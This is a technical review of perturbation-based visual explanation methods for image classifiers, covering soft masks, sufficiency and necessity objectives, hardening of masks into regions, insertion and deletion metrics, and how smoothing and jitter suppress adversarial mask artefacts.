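# Soft masks for sufficiency and necessity in visual explanation, and what is lost when they are made discrete

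## Explaining an image classifier by keeping and removing regions

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed list. The scores depend on millions of learned numbers, and a person cannot tell by inspecting those numbers which part of a photograph produced the label "dog". Saliency methods assign every pixel a value, which is higher when the pixel matters more to the score. Some compute these values from gradients inside the network. Others, called perturbation methods, hide part of the image, run the classifier again and record how the score changes.

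One family of perturbation methods learns which parts of an image to hide, using a mask that assigns each pixel or region a number between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts these numbers until the visible part of the image preserves the prediction, or until hiding that part destroys it. People who use these explanations usually want a definite region, so the graded mask has to be converted into an outline, and the outlined region may not affect the prediction as the mask did.

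The set-up starts with a classifier whose weights stay fixed (a "frozen" classifier), an image x and a target class, usually the label with the highest score. Write f(x) for the score of the target class, and let S be a set of pixels or of larger patches. To learn what S contributes, one would like to give the classifier S and nothing else, but most classifiers accept only complete images. Some other content, the fill, has to occupy the hidden places: grey, blur, noise or another picture. The mixture of original and fill is the composite image:

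x̃ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ a

Here m is the mask, a is the fill, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it with the fill. At a value of 0.3, a pixel of brightness 200 over a fill of brightness 100 becomes 130. A hard mask has only values of 0 or 1, so it defines a definite set S. A soft mask includes values in between. The fill is never quite neutral. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a green fill, which can act as evidence for grass and so raise the score of "giraffe".

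### Sufficient regions and necessary regions

One can test a region of an image by showing only that region or by hiding only that region. Dabkowski and Gal brought this pair of tests into computer vision. They defined the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of several seals, the sufficient region is a small piece of one seal's face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier labels it "seal" with more than 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence for all the seals. In the same year, Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) described a "preservation game" and a "deletion game" with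 the same two aims.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2024) defines sufficiency and necessity exactly. Let v(S) be the average score when S keeps its original content and everything outside S is replaced with a fill drawn from a chosen distribution. Then v equals f(x) when the whole image is kept and a baseline, v(∅), when nothing is kept. Let ρ be a distance between two scores, such as the absolute difference, and let ε be a tolerance.

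- S is ε-sufficient if ρ(f(x), v(S)) ≤ ε. Keeping S alone leaves the score almost where it was.
- S is ε-necessary if ρ(v(Sᶜ), v(∅)) ≤ ε, where Sᶜ is everything outside S. Hiding S leaves a score almost as uninformative as that of an image with nothing left in it.

The whole image trivially passes both tests, so the definitions are useful only with a limit on the region's size. Bharti and colleagues cap the number of pixels and minimise the distance. Dabkowski and Gal instead find their smallest regions by fixing the confidence and minimising the area.

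A region can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, the score for "dog" is 0.95, the baseline is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.05. The scores in the table are invented for illustration.

| Region S | Score with only S kept | Score with only S hidden | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.92 | 0.93 | yes | no |
| Right dog | 0.92 | 0.93 | yes | no |
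| Both dogs | 0.94 | 0.04 | yes | yes |

If an image shows two dogs, either is sufficient for the label "dog", but neither is necessary, because hiding one leaves the other in view. If a classifier gives "bicycle" a high score only when both wheels are visible, each wheel is necessary but not sufficient. Measures of sufficiency and necessity can therefore rank explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that, for some model and input, two criteria from text classification that correspond to sufficiency and necessity rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

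Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern as in the two-dogs example when they optimised masks for brain scans in which a neural network had detected bleeding. In the scans they show, the sufficient masks mark one or two of the haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary masks cover at least part of every one. A radiologist who saw only the sufficient mask would not learn that the network also responds to the other bleeds. In one scan, hiding the necessary region lowered the network's score to about 0.64, its output for the average image. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is still closer to "haemorrhage" than to "no haemorrhage", so removing a region that is necessary in this sense may not reverse the diagnosis. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, instead define a region as necessary if hiding it changes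 the classifier's top-ranked label.

Bharti and colleagues call a region S super-sufficient if S and every larger set that contains it are ε-sufficient. Such a region must overlap every ε-necessary region N if ε is less than half the gap between the original score f(x) and the baseline. If S and N shared no pixels, hiding N would leave all of S visible, so the score would stay within ε of f(x). Because N is necessary, the same score would also be within ε of the baseline. The original score and the baseline would then differ by at most 2ε, which contradicts the condition on ε.

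The condition is a real restriction, because adding more of the original image can change the classification. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a ladybug in which a small set of pixels is enough for ResNet-50, a widely used network, to give the correct label. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label is "ladybug" again.

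An image can have more than one sufficient region. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the area. Their counts of separate regions per image are inconsistent. One summary gives a mean of 1.87 non-overlapping regions and a most common value of two, while another gives only one region for 79% of images. Even by the lower count, about a fifth of the images have two or more. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same 90% criterion to superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar pixels, and also collects several minimal sets for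 one image.

### Why the search uses soft masks

Finding the best region means choosing among a very large number of subsets. Vision transformers, a common type of classifier, typically divide an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022, *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*). Each patch is either in S or out of it, which gives 2¹⁹⁶ subsets, or about 10⁵⁹. Fixing the size at 20 patches still leaves about 10²⁷ subsets. If S is chosen pixel by pixel from a 224 × 224 image, the number of subsets has about 15,000 digits.

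Choosing the best 20 patches is hard because a patch's value can depend on which others are visible. In the image with two dogs, the value of the right dog's patches depends on whether the left dog is already visible. If each patch added a fixed amount to the score, one could measure the patches one at a time and take the best 20, however many combinations there were. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) asked whether some set of at most k inputs fixes the output with a given probability when the remaining inputs are random. They proved that for Boolean circuits, which neural networks of moderate size can represent, answering this question is NP^PP-complete in the worst case. Complexity theorists assume that NP^PP is significantly harder than NP.

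Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Keeping all d inputs gives an answer at most d times larger than necessary. Macdonald and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1, even though this is barely better than d when α is small. Kelly and Chockler obtained a related result for their own definitions, whose decision problems are co-NP-complete. These theorems explain why practical methods use heuristics, but they concern the hardest instances, and a trained classifier with an ordinary photograph may be easier.

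The usual heuristic is continuous relaxation, which lets every entry of the mask take any value in [0,1]. Macdonald and colleagues replace the set S with a vector s in [0,1]^d, and the number of elements in S with the sum of the entries of s. The composite becomes a weighted mixture, as in the formula above. They then minimise the expected change in the score plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the entries of s. Every hard mask is still available as one of the 2^d corners of the box [0,1]^d.

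What the relaxation buys is a derivative. A pixel that can only be in or out offers no small step to try. With a continuous mask, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in one entry:

∂f(x̃)/∂mᵢ = (xᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂f(x̃)/∂x̃ᵢ

(For a colour image, one sums the right-hand side over the three channels.) A single backward pass through the network gives these derivatives for all the mask entries, and gradient descent updates the entries together. Because of the factor xᵢ − aᵢ, the derivative is zero when a pixel is identical to its fill, whatever the pixel's role in the picture.

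Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, which need not be the best mask. The relaxed problem also has solutions that don't correspond to any set of patches. A patch with a mask value of 0.5 is neither in S nor outside it, and the classifier may respond to the half-faded patch as strongly as to the original. Under the size penalty, ten patches at 0.5 receive the same penalty as five at 1. How many intermediate values remain depends on how a method builds its mask. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, chose a soft mask because selecting a discrete set of pixels is combinatorial, and their construction typically leaves only a narrow band of intermediate values between the kept and the replaced pixels.

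### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers commonly score a finished saliency map with two measures from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also proposes a saliency method that averages random masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for the masked image. Both measures first sort the pixels from highest map value to lowest.

The deletion test starts from the original image, sets pixels to a constant value in batches, beginning with the highest ranked, and records the class score after each batch. The deletion AUC is the area under the curve of score against the fraction of pixels removed. A low value is good because it means the score fell sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion AUC of 0.108 and an insertion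 AUC of 0.727 for their method, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method.

Insertion and deletion use the map's values only to sort the pixels. Take an image of four pixels and two masks, (0.95, 0.90, 0.05, 0.00) and (0.53, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50). The first keeps two pixels nearly intact and hides the others, while the second fades the whole image by about half. The resulting composites have little in common, but both masks put the pixels in the same order, so they receive identical insertion and deletion scores. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) rescaled the values of a real map for a bird photograph to produce four versions, ranging from diffuse to sharply focused, and all four had the same insertion and deletion scores.

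Each point on an insertion curve in effect tests whether one hard set, the k highest-ranked pixels, is sufficient when shown over a blurred background. A deletion curve tests at each point whether such a set is necessary, by replacing its pixels with a constant fill. The area under either curve averages over every size k, so it can be good even when the one region a user receives performs poorly. Hard masks are also awkward to score this way because all their kept pixels tie for first place, so the score depends on the tie-breaking rule.

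Part of the deletion curve may also reflect how the network behaves on unfamiliar input. Gomez and colleagues found that by the time deletion had masked 40% of an image, the network's internal representation was already far from those of ordinary test images. Insertion and deletion are still widely used. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a network that learns to produce maps that score well on both measures, which required a differentiable substitute for them.

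### The soft mask and the reported region

An optimiser in this family evaluates a soft mask through composites in which many pixels may be partly faded, but the user often receives a hard mask. Converting a soft mask into a hard one is called hardening. It needs a rule, such as a threshold on the values or a top-k cut, which keeps the k highest-valued pixels whatever their values. Shanklin and colleagues describe the top-k cut as the most common way to select a set of features from a list of importance scores.

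Hardening a soft mask restores the faded pixels above the threshold to full strength and completely replaces those below it. This produces a new composite image, on which the classifier may not have been run during optimisation. The hardening loss is the change in sufficiency, necessity or area between the soft and hard masks when the fill is the same. It is an open question how large this loss is, and whether a region obtained by thresholding a soft mask can still be called sufficient or necessary.

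## Objectives that combine sufficiency and necessity

The loss used to optimise a soft mask determines what the mask's high values mean. Some losses make them mark a region that is sufficient for the prediction, and others a region that is necessary for it. Several methods combine both requirements in one loss, because a user learns more from a region that meets both than from a region that meets only one.

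Papers differ on whether high mask values mark the explanation or the background. Here m always marks the region offered as the explanation, and two scores describe how the classifier responds to it:

K(m) = f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ a)

R(m) = f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ a)

K is the kept score, computed with only the marked region visible, and R is the removed score, computed with only the rest of the image visible. The second formula applies the inverted mask 1 − m. A(m) is the mask's area, either the sum or the average of its entries, which differ only by a constant factor.

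### The preservation and deletion games

Fong and Vedaldi wrote the two tests as separate problems. Their preservation game minimises

λ A(m) − K(m)

and their deletion game minimises

λ A(m) + R(m).

The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the mask's area. The published masks come from playing the deletion game on GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with λ = 0.0001 and a 28 × 28 mask enlarged to the size of the image. Under the formula as printed, an entry is added to the mask if doing so lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001, and the penalty for covering the whole image is about 0.08. Further terms keep the mask smooth, so that it hides evidence rather than fooling the network with fine patterns.

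Fong and Vedaldi describe some of the resulting regions, such as the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck, as "minimally sufficient parts". The deletion game shows that the label disappears when the face is blurred, but it does not test whether the face alone is sufficient for the label. The face alone could be too little, just as one wheel is too little for "bicycle".

The preservation game has the opposite weakness. A necessary mask has to cover both dogs in the photograph, but in this game, once the first dog is visible, including the second adds area and barely raises the kept score. The optimiser can therefore select either dog, and the mask doesn't show that the other would have worked as well.

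Necessary masks are not always larger than sufficient ones. They were larger for Dabkowski and Gal's seals, but Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed that the deletion game generally gave sparser masks than the preservation game. They explain that removing the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. They optimise every pixel separately and without smoothing, so a mask can make an object unrecognisable to the network by hiding scattered details. A necessary mask must cover part of every object that could support the label, but it need not cover any of them completely.

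### Both tests in one loss

Dabkowski and Gal combined the tests in a loss with four terms:

λ₁ TV(m) + λ₂ A(m) − log K(m) + λ₃ R(m)^λ₄

TV is the total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so a smooth mask has a low TV. A(m) is the average mask value. For ImageNet they chose λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3.

The logarithm penalizes a failed sufficiency test heavily. Its term is 0.11 when the kept probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The exponent of 0.3 matters when the removed probability is already low. Lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the last term from 1.26 to 0.63, but with an exponent of 1 the term would fall by only 0.045.

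The area term can never exceed 0.001. A mask of ones everywhere has no edges, keeps the image intact when applied and leaves only fill when inverted, so the area term is the only one that penalises it. The tight masks in the paper are therefore probably due in large part to the training procedure. Dabkowski and Gal train a second network on 250,000 ImageNet images to produce a mask from an image and a class label in a single pass, rather than optimising a mask for each image. When they supplied only correct labels, the network learned to ignore the label and mark the dominant object. They therefore supplied a wrong label 30% of the time and applied only the area term in those cases, which makes an empty mask the best answer.

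A simpler combination subtracts one score from the other. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, call this the hybrid objective and maximise

K(m) − R(m)

over masks of a fixed area. Subtraction allows success on one test to pay for failure on the other. A mask with K = 0.9 and R = 0.4 ties with a mask that has K = 0.5 and R = 0. Leaving out area and smoothness, Dabkowski and Gal's loss is about 3.9 for the first mask and 0.7 for the second, so it strongly favours the mask that destroys the prediction, even though that mask only half preserves it.

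Fong and colleagues also use the class score before the softmax, the final step that converts a network's scores into probabilities. These raw scores have no upper limit, so a mask can compensate for a high removed score by raising the kept score above that of the original image. For example, in a photograph of a porcupine, a mask covering about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph. At about 20%, hiding the marked region brought the score close to that of a fully blurred image. Fong and colleagues used the preservation form for their main experiments and the hybrid to check that randomising the network's weights changes the masks. The porcupine example suggests that when an image has one compact object, a sufficient mask may also be necessary, in which case a second term adds little.

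*iGOS++* (2020) calls its combination "bilateral perturbations". Its predecessor, I-GOS, used only the deletion game but chose each step differently. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by the same group, I-GOS lowers the removed score for the original image and for versions of it faded towards a baseline image. It does this with integrated gradients, which accumulate gradients along the path between the two images. The aim is a step direction that stays useful beyond small changes to the current mask.

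The newer method adds the kept score, so that its core is to minimise R(m) − K(m) along with penalties on the mask. It learns one mask for each test, m₁ and m₂, and multiplies the fractions of each pixel that the two leave in the background. In the convention used here the result is

m = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

A pixel with a value of 0.5 in both masks gets 0.75, and no pixel gets a lower value than it has in either mask. The same review describes applying the method to a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Although the network had trained on more than 10,000 images, the maps sometimes highlighted characters printed on the X-ray. Grad-CAM's coarser maps had highlighted only the chest area.

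Combining the tests also discards information. In *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues hide or keep the image regions picked out by a network's internal feature maps, rather than optimising a mask. They compute separate importance values for sufficiency and necessity and display both. For two species of kingfisher, the sufficiency maps highlight the head and neck, which the species share, while the necessity maps highlight the belly, where they differ. One photograph of a belted kingfisher showed a red belly, and the network classified the bird as a ringed kingfisher. A single mask over head and belly would not have separated the evidence for the family from the evidence for the species.

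Their scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet follow the same division. Necessity alone gives the better deletion AUC (0.137, against 0.222 for sufficiency alone; lower is better), and sufficiency alone gives the better insertion AUC (0.692, against 0.655; higher is better). Using both gives a deletion AUC of 0.132 and an insertion AUC of 0.699, slightly better than either alone on both metrics.

### Weights without a common unit

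Most of these losses add up quantities of different kinds. Fong and colleagues objected that in the preservation game the model's response, the mask's area and its regularity "are not commensurate". Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks.

Suppose one region covers 10% of an image and has a kept score of 0.80, while another covers 30% and has a kept score of 0.95. If A(m) is the fraction of the image covered, the preservation game selects the larger region when λ is below 0.75 and the smaller one when λ is above it. The classifier does not determine which λ is right. Replacing probabilities with raw scores also changes the balance between score and area, even if λ stays the same.

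The table shows the terms as parts of a loss to be minimised. It omits smoothness terms.

| Loss | Sufficiency term | Necessity term | Control of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation game | −K(m) | none | weighted penalty |
| Deletion game | none | R(m) | weighted penalty |
| Masking network | −log K(m) | 5 R(m)^0.3 | weighted penalty |
| Hybrid | −K(m) | R(m) | fixed area |
| Bilateral perturbations | −K(m) | R(m) | weighted penalty |
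| Convex combination | α × distance of K(m) from the original score | (1 − α) × distance of R(m) from the baseline | size limit in theory, weighted penalty in practice |

Fixing the area removes one arbitrary weight but does not determine how to weight sufficiency against necessity. The hybrid simply weights them equally.

### The convex combination

Bharti, Yi and Sulam make that balance explicit. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* they write the sufficiency error of a region as Δsuf(S) = ρ(f(x), v(S)) and its necessity error as Δnec(S) = ρ(v(Sᶜ), v(∅)), the two distances in their definitions. They then minimise

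α Δsuf(S) + (1 − α) Δnec(S)

over regions of at most τ pixels, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only sufficiency counts, and at α = 0 only necessity.

Both errors are distances between scores, so they share a unit. They also have fixed targets, unlike the terms of the games. In the brain scans, where the baseline is about 0.64, optimizing the deletion game would keep pushing the removed score towards zero, whereas with these errors a removed score of 0.3 is an error of 0.34. A kept score above the original also counts as an error, so overshoot like that in the porcupine example is not rewarded.

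The value of the combined loss bounds each error separately. Suppose a region has the value ε, with α strictly between 0 and 1:

α Δsuf(S) + (1 − α) Δnec(S) = ε

Both errors are distances, so neither term can be negative. Dropping the second term leaves α Δsuf(S) ≤ ε, so Δsuf(S) ≤ ε/α. Dropping the first leaves Δnec(S) ≤ ε/(1 − α). The region is therefore ε/α-sufficient and ε/(1 − α)-necessary.

For ε = 0.03 and α = 0.5, both errors are at most 0.06. At α = 0.9, the sufficiency error is at most 0.033, but the necessity error may be as large as 0.30. Whether 0.30 is tolerable depends on the gap between the original score and the baseline. In the two-dogs example, the gap is 0.93, and the bound allows a score of up to 0.32 after removal. In the brain scans, the gap is at most 0.36, and the same bound would allow a score of 0.94 after removal, which would be little evidence of necessity.

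The proof uses only the value ε, so it also holds for a soft mask if K(m) and R(m) replace v(S) and v(Sᶜ). The resulting bounds describe the soft mask. Hardening the mask changes ε, so ε has to be recomputed for the hardened version.

The invented scores for the two dogs show how the best region depends on α. Keeping one dog gives a sufficiency error of 0.03 and a necessity error of 0.91. Keeping both lowers these errors to 0.01 and 0.02. With an area penalty of 0.1 per dog, the totals are as follows.

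| α | One dog | Both dogs | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.210 | one dog |
| 0.95 | 0.174 | 0.211 | one dog |
| 0.9 | 0.218 | 0.211 | both dogs |
| 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.215 | both dogs |
| 0 | 1.010 | 0.220 | both dogs |

As α decreases, the best region switches from one dog to both at α ≈ 0.91, then stays the same down to α = 0. When an image contains redundant objects, even a small weight on necessity can make the best region include all of them.

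Bharti and colleagues varied α across its whole range only for tabular data, with ten features per example. They counted how many features differed between the best set at each α and the best set at α = 0, averaged over 100 examples. For a linear regression, the difference grew steadily with α when the set was limited to three features. When nine were allowed, the set hardly changed until α passed 0.8, then changed sharply. In a second experiment, they predicted from census data whether Californians earned more than $50,000, and there the results with the nine-feature limit were much like those with the three-feature limit. Because these are averages, individual examples may still have switched abruptly at different values of α even where the difference grew steadily.

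### When the sufficient and necessary regions overlap

A region is super-necessary if it and every set containing it are ε-necessary. As with the overlap result for super-sufficient regions, a super-necessary region must share pixels with every ε-sufficient region, provided that ε is less than half the gap between the original score and the baseline. The proof is the same with sufficiency and necessity exchanged.

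Let S be super-sufficient with τ₁ pixels and N be super-necessary with τ₂ pixels, under the same condition on ε. Their union is ε-sufficient because it contains S, and ε-necessary because it contains N. Its combined loss is an average of two errors that are each at most ε, so the loss is at most ε for any α. Because S and N overlap, the union has fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ pixels, and it has at least as many as the larger of the two masks. For example, if τ₁ = 20 and τ₂ = 35, the union has between 35 and 54 pixels. If S lies inside N, the union is N.

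The theorem guarantees that a good region of this size exists, but not that the union is the smallest such region, that it fits within the size limit τ, or that an optimiser will find it. In their discussion, Bharti and colleagues call N "the solution" of the combined problem when it contains S, but the proof shows only that N achieves a loss of at most ε.

The conditions on all larger sets are demanding. Super-sufficiency, for example, must hold even for larger sets that no optimiser would choose, such as the ladybug's sufficient pixels plus the few that turn the label into "eft". The nearest measurement comes from Fong and colleagues, who found that the kept score rises with the area of the optimised mask for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. But they optimised a separate mask for each area, so a larger mask need not contain a smaller one, and they compared only areas smaller than the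 one at which the score matched the original image's.

Super-sufficiency can force a region to include pixels from an area that lowers the score. In a truck image from Fong and Vedaldi, perturbing a box around the back bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. With that fill and a tolerance of 0.1, the set of all pixels outside the box is not sufficient in Bharti and colleagues' sense, because its score is 0.133 too high. Any super-sufficient region must therefore include part of the box.

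Bharti and colleagues also relate the combined loss to the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players by averaging what each contributes over all the orders in which they could join. They treat S and Sᶜ as the only two players, and the payoff is higher the closer the score is to the original. The Shapley value of S is at least the gap minus the combined loss at α = ½. The printed theorem allows any α, but its proof works only for ½. The theorem fails for the two dogs at α = 1, where it would require the left dog's Shapley value to be at least 0.90, but the value is 0.46.

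The errors also have a statistical meaning if the classifier outputs the true probability of the label and the fill follows the true distribution of the hidden pixels given the visible ones. A small sufficiency error then means that the pixels outside S add little to what S already reveals about the label. A constant fill, such as an average image, does not meet the second condition.

### Experiments on brain scans and faces

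Bharti and colleagues used 20 brain scans in which a ResNet-18 network had detected bleeding. They optimised a separate 512 × 512 mask for each scan and each value of α (0, 0.5 and 1). They penalised the mask's area and roughness, and filled removed pixels from the average training image. Each mask value was the probability of keeping a pixel, and the optimiser averaged the score over ten masks sampled from these probabilities. The loss printed in the appendix contains the sufficiency error twice and omits the necessity error. This must be a misprint, since α would otherwise have no effect.

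Before scoring the masks, they rescaled each one by setting the top 1% of its nonzero values to 1 and dividing the rest by the smallest value in that top 1%. They then thresholded the masks at values between 0 and 1 and computed the sufficiency error, necessity error and size of each resulting hard mask. They did the same with maps from four existing methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM.

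Above a threshold of 0.1, only the masks optimised for sufficiency or for both aims remained small and sufficient. Only the masks optimised for necessity or for both were necessary at all. The masks for both aims passed both tests but covered a larger area. In the scans shown, the masks at α = 0.5 were nearly identical to those at α = 0, while the masks at α = 1 left out some of the bleeds. In the two-dogs table, too, giving necessity half the weight has the same effect as giving it all the weight. Three values of α are too few to show where between 0.5 and 1 the change occurs, or whether it is sudden.

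The optimised masks stayed about the same size across thresholds, which suggests that few of their rescaled values were intermediate. Hardening them may therefore lose little, but Bharti and colleagues report no scores for the soft masks, so the actual loss is unknown.

The second experiment used CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 celebrity faces, and a ResNet-18 that recognises smiles with about 94% accuracy. Bharti and colleagues trained one masking network for α = 0 and another for α = 1, and scored them on 100 smiling faces with the same thresholding. The sufficient masks cover only the smile, and the necessary masks add mainly the dimples and the eyes.

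The necessary masks were also more sufficient than the masks optimised for sufficiency, which Bharti and colleagues attribute to the necessary masks being slightly larger. But the weight on area was 0.1 for the necessary masks and 1 for the sufficient ones. A tenfold lower weight would be expected to produce larger masks even if necessity and sufficiency required regions of the same size, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from α.

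To illustrate the masks, they hid each region and used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill the gap to match the rest of the face. With the sufficient region hidden, the generator consistently drew another smile, presumably because the eyes and cheeks still looked like a smiling person's. With the necessary region hidden, half of the generated faces had no smile. The optimisation had instead replaced hidden pixels with their average over the training images. The pictures therefore show that the regions give plausible results under a more realistic fill, but they do not test the loss that produced the masks.

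## How soft masks are built and what fills the hidden pixels

Two methods can minimise the same loss and still return different masks, because the loss does not determine how the mask's values are stored, how smooth the mask has to be or what replaces the hidden pixels. These choices also affect how many intermediate values remain in the final mask and what input the classifier receives where the mask is 0.5.

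### From a grid of numbers to a gradient step

Many later methods vary a procedure that Fong and Vedaldi published in 2017. With their settings for GoogLeNet, it runs as follows.

1. The mask starts as a 28 × 28 grid, so the optimiser adjusts 784 numbers rather than one for each of the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The first mask marks a disc in the centre. It is the smallest disc whose removal lowers the score by 99% of the drop that blurring the whole image would cause.
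2. The program enlarges the grid eightfold in each direction and blurs it slightly, so that values change gradually from one cell to the next.
3. It shifts the mask against the image by a random zero to three pixels. This is the jitter.
4. It forms the composite image with this mask.
5. The classifier scores the composite in a forward pass, and the program adds the penalties for area and roughness.
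6. A backward pass gives the derivative of the total with respect to each of the 784 numbers. The optimiser moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearer limit.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat 300 times.

The coarse grid changes what the gradient can respond to. Let Mᵢ be the enlarged mask at pixel i, and let Uᵢⱼ be the weight of grid cell j in that pixel, so that Mᵢ = Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ mⱼ. The chain rule then gives

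∂f/∂mⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂Mᵢ

The gradient for each grid value is a weighted sum of the derivatives for all the pixels it influences, which include at least the 64 in its own cell, so the optimiser can act only on the combined effect of a whole patch. If revealing one pixel raises the score and revealing its neighbour lowers it by as much, the two derivatives nearly cancel.

### Masks that work as adversarial examples

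Fong and Vedaldi added the jitter, the coarse grid and the roughness penalty because masks without them found adversarial patterns. An adversarial example is an image with small, carefully chosen changes that make a classifier give the wrong label, although a person sees no difference. A mask can produce such changes, as the composite shows when written differently:

x̃ = x + (1 − m) ⊙ (a − x)

The second term is a perturbation added to the original image. If a pixel differs from its fill by 100 brightness levels, a mask value of 0.97 changes it by only three levels. Thousands of such changes in the right places can stop the classifier from assigning a label. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of a tabby cat that looks the same after masking, but the classifier no longer recognises the cat. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask adds fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another,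 it adds sharp artefacts to the sky but leaves the pole it should have deleted.

These masks lower the score as the deletion game requires, but the pixels they mark matter only in combination with that exact pattern. Losses for necessity seem more prone to this problem than losses for sufficiency. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared the two and saw more artefacts in the masks optimised to destroy a prediction. They suspect that destroying a prediction is easier than preserving it. ImageNet has 999 other labels, and a pattern that raises the score of any of them can lower the target label's score.

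Jitter makes precise patterns unreliable. If a mask alternates between two values from one pixel to the next, a shift of one pixel reverses the pattern, so the pattern's effect averages out over many random shifts. These shifts hardly affect a marked region dozens of pixels wide.

Fong and Vedaldi's roughness penalty, total variation, raises each difference between neighbouring mask values to the power of 3, whereas Dabkowski and Gal's squares it. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty under any exponent. If the mask instead climbs in four steps of 0.25, the total is still 1 with absolute differences, but 0.25 with squares and 0.06 with cubes. Both published penalties therefore favour a gradual ramp around every region, even when the half-faded pixels do not help the classifier.

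High exponents also make the penalty on faint patterns small. A checkerboard that alternates between 1 and 0.97 over all pixels of a 224 × 224 mask has a penalty of about 3,000 with plain differences, 90 with squares and 3 with cubes. The sharp outline of a square 100 pixels wide has a penalty of 400 in each case. A cubed penalty alone would do little to suppress the faint pattern on a full-resolution mask, which is a reason to combine it with jitter and a coarse grid.

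Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, used VGG19, another ImageNet classifier, to measure what such safeguards contribute to I-GOS, their variant of the deletion game. Besides using total variation, I-GOS adds fresh random noise to the image at each gradient evaluation, which serves a similar purpose to jitter.

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion AUC, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion AUC, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion AUC, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion AUC, 28 × 28 mask |
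|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| Without total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| Without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Without total variation, the masks destroy the prediction slightly better (a lower deletion AUC), but the pixels they mark support it much less (a lower insertion AUC), as one would expect of adversarial masks. The losses are smaller on the 28 × 28 grid, which already rules out fine patterns. In a photograph of a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, the mask made with noise covers the whole of the legs. Qi and colleagues suggest that the mask made without noise may only break each leg, which is enough to lower the score.

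However, a coarse grid cannot follow thin objects, and a strong smoothness penalty can erase them. Chang and colleagues found that a stronger total variation penalty removed more artefacts but risked removing the signal as well. iGOS++ uses a version of this penalty that depends on the image. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes multiplying each difference in the mask by exp(−(∇I)²/σ²), where ∇I is the change in the image at that point and σ sets the sensitivity. Where the image has a uniform colour, the factor is near 1 and a change in the mask is penalised almost fully. At a strong edge, the factor is near 0 and a change is barely penalised, so the mask's borders tend to follow the outlines of objects. Even with these penalties, a smooth outline can resemble an object and act as evidence itself.

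### Extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues replaced the weighted penalties with constraints. They fix the fraction a of the image that the mask may keep, and look for the smooth mask of that size with the highest kept score:

m_a = argmax K(m), where m is smooth and its entries add up to a·n

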